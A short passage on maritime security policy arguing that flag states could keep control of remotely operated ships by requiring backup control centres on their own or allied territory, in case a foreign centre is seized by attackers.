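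Certificates work too slowly in an emergency. Halog and Margat give the example of attackers seizing a foreign centre, where the flag state cannot send its own police. The ship is easier to protect, because IMO requires a way to cut off a compromised centre. If the flag state required a backup centre in its own territory, or in a country it has an agreement with, it could restore control over the ship without first recovering the seized centre.
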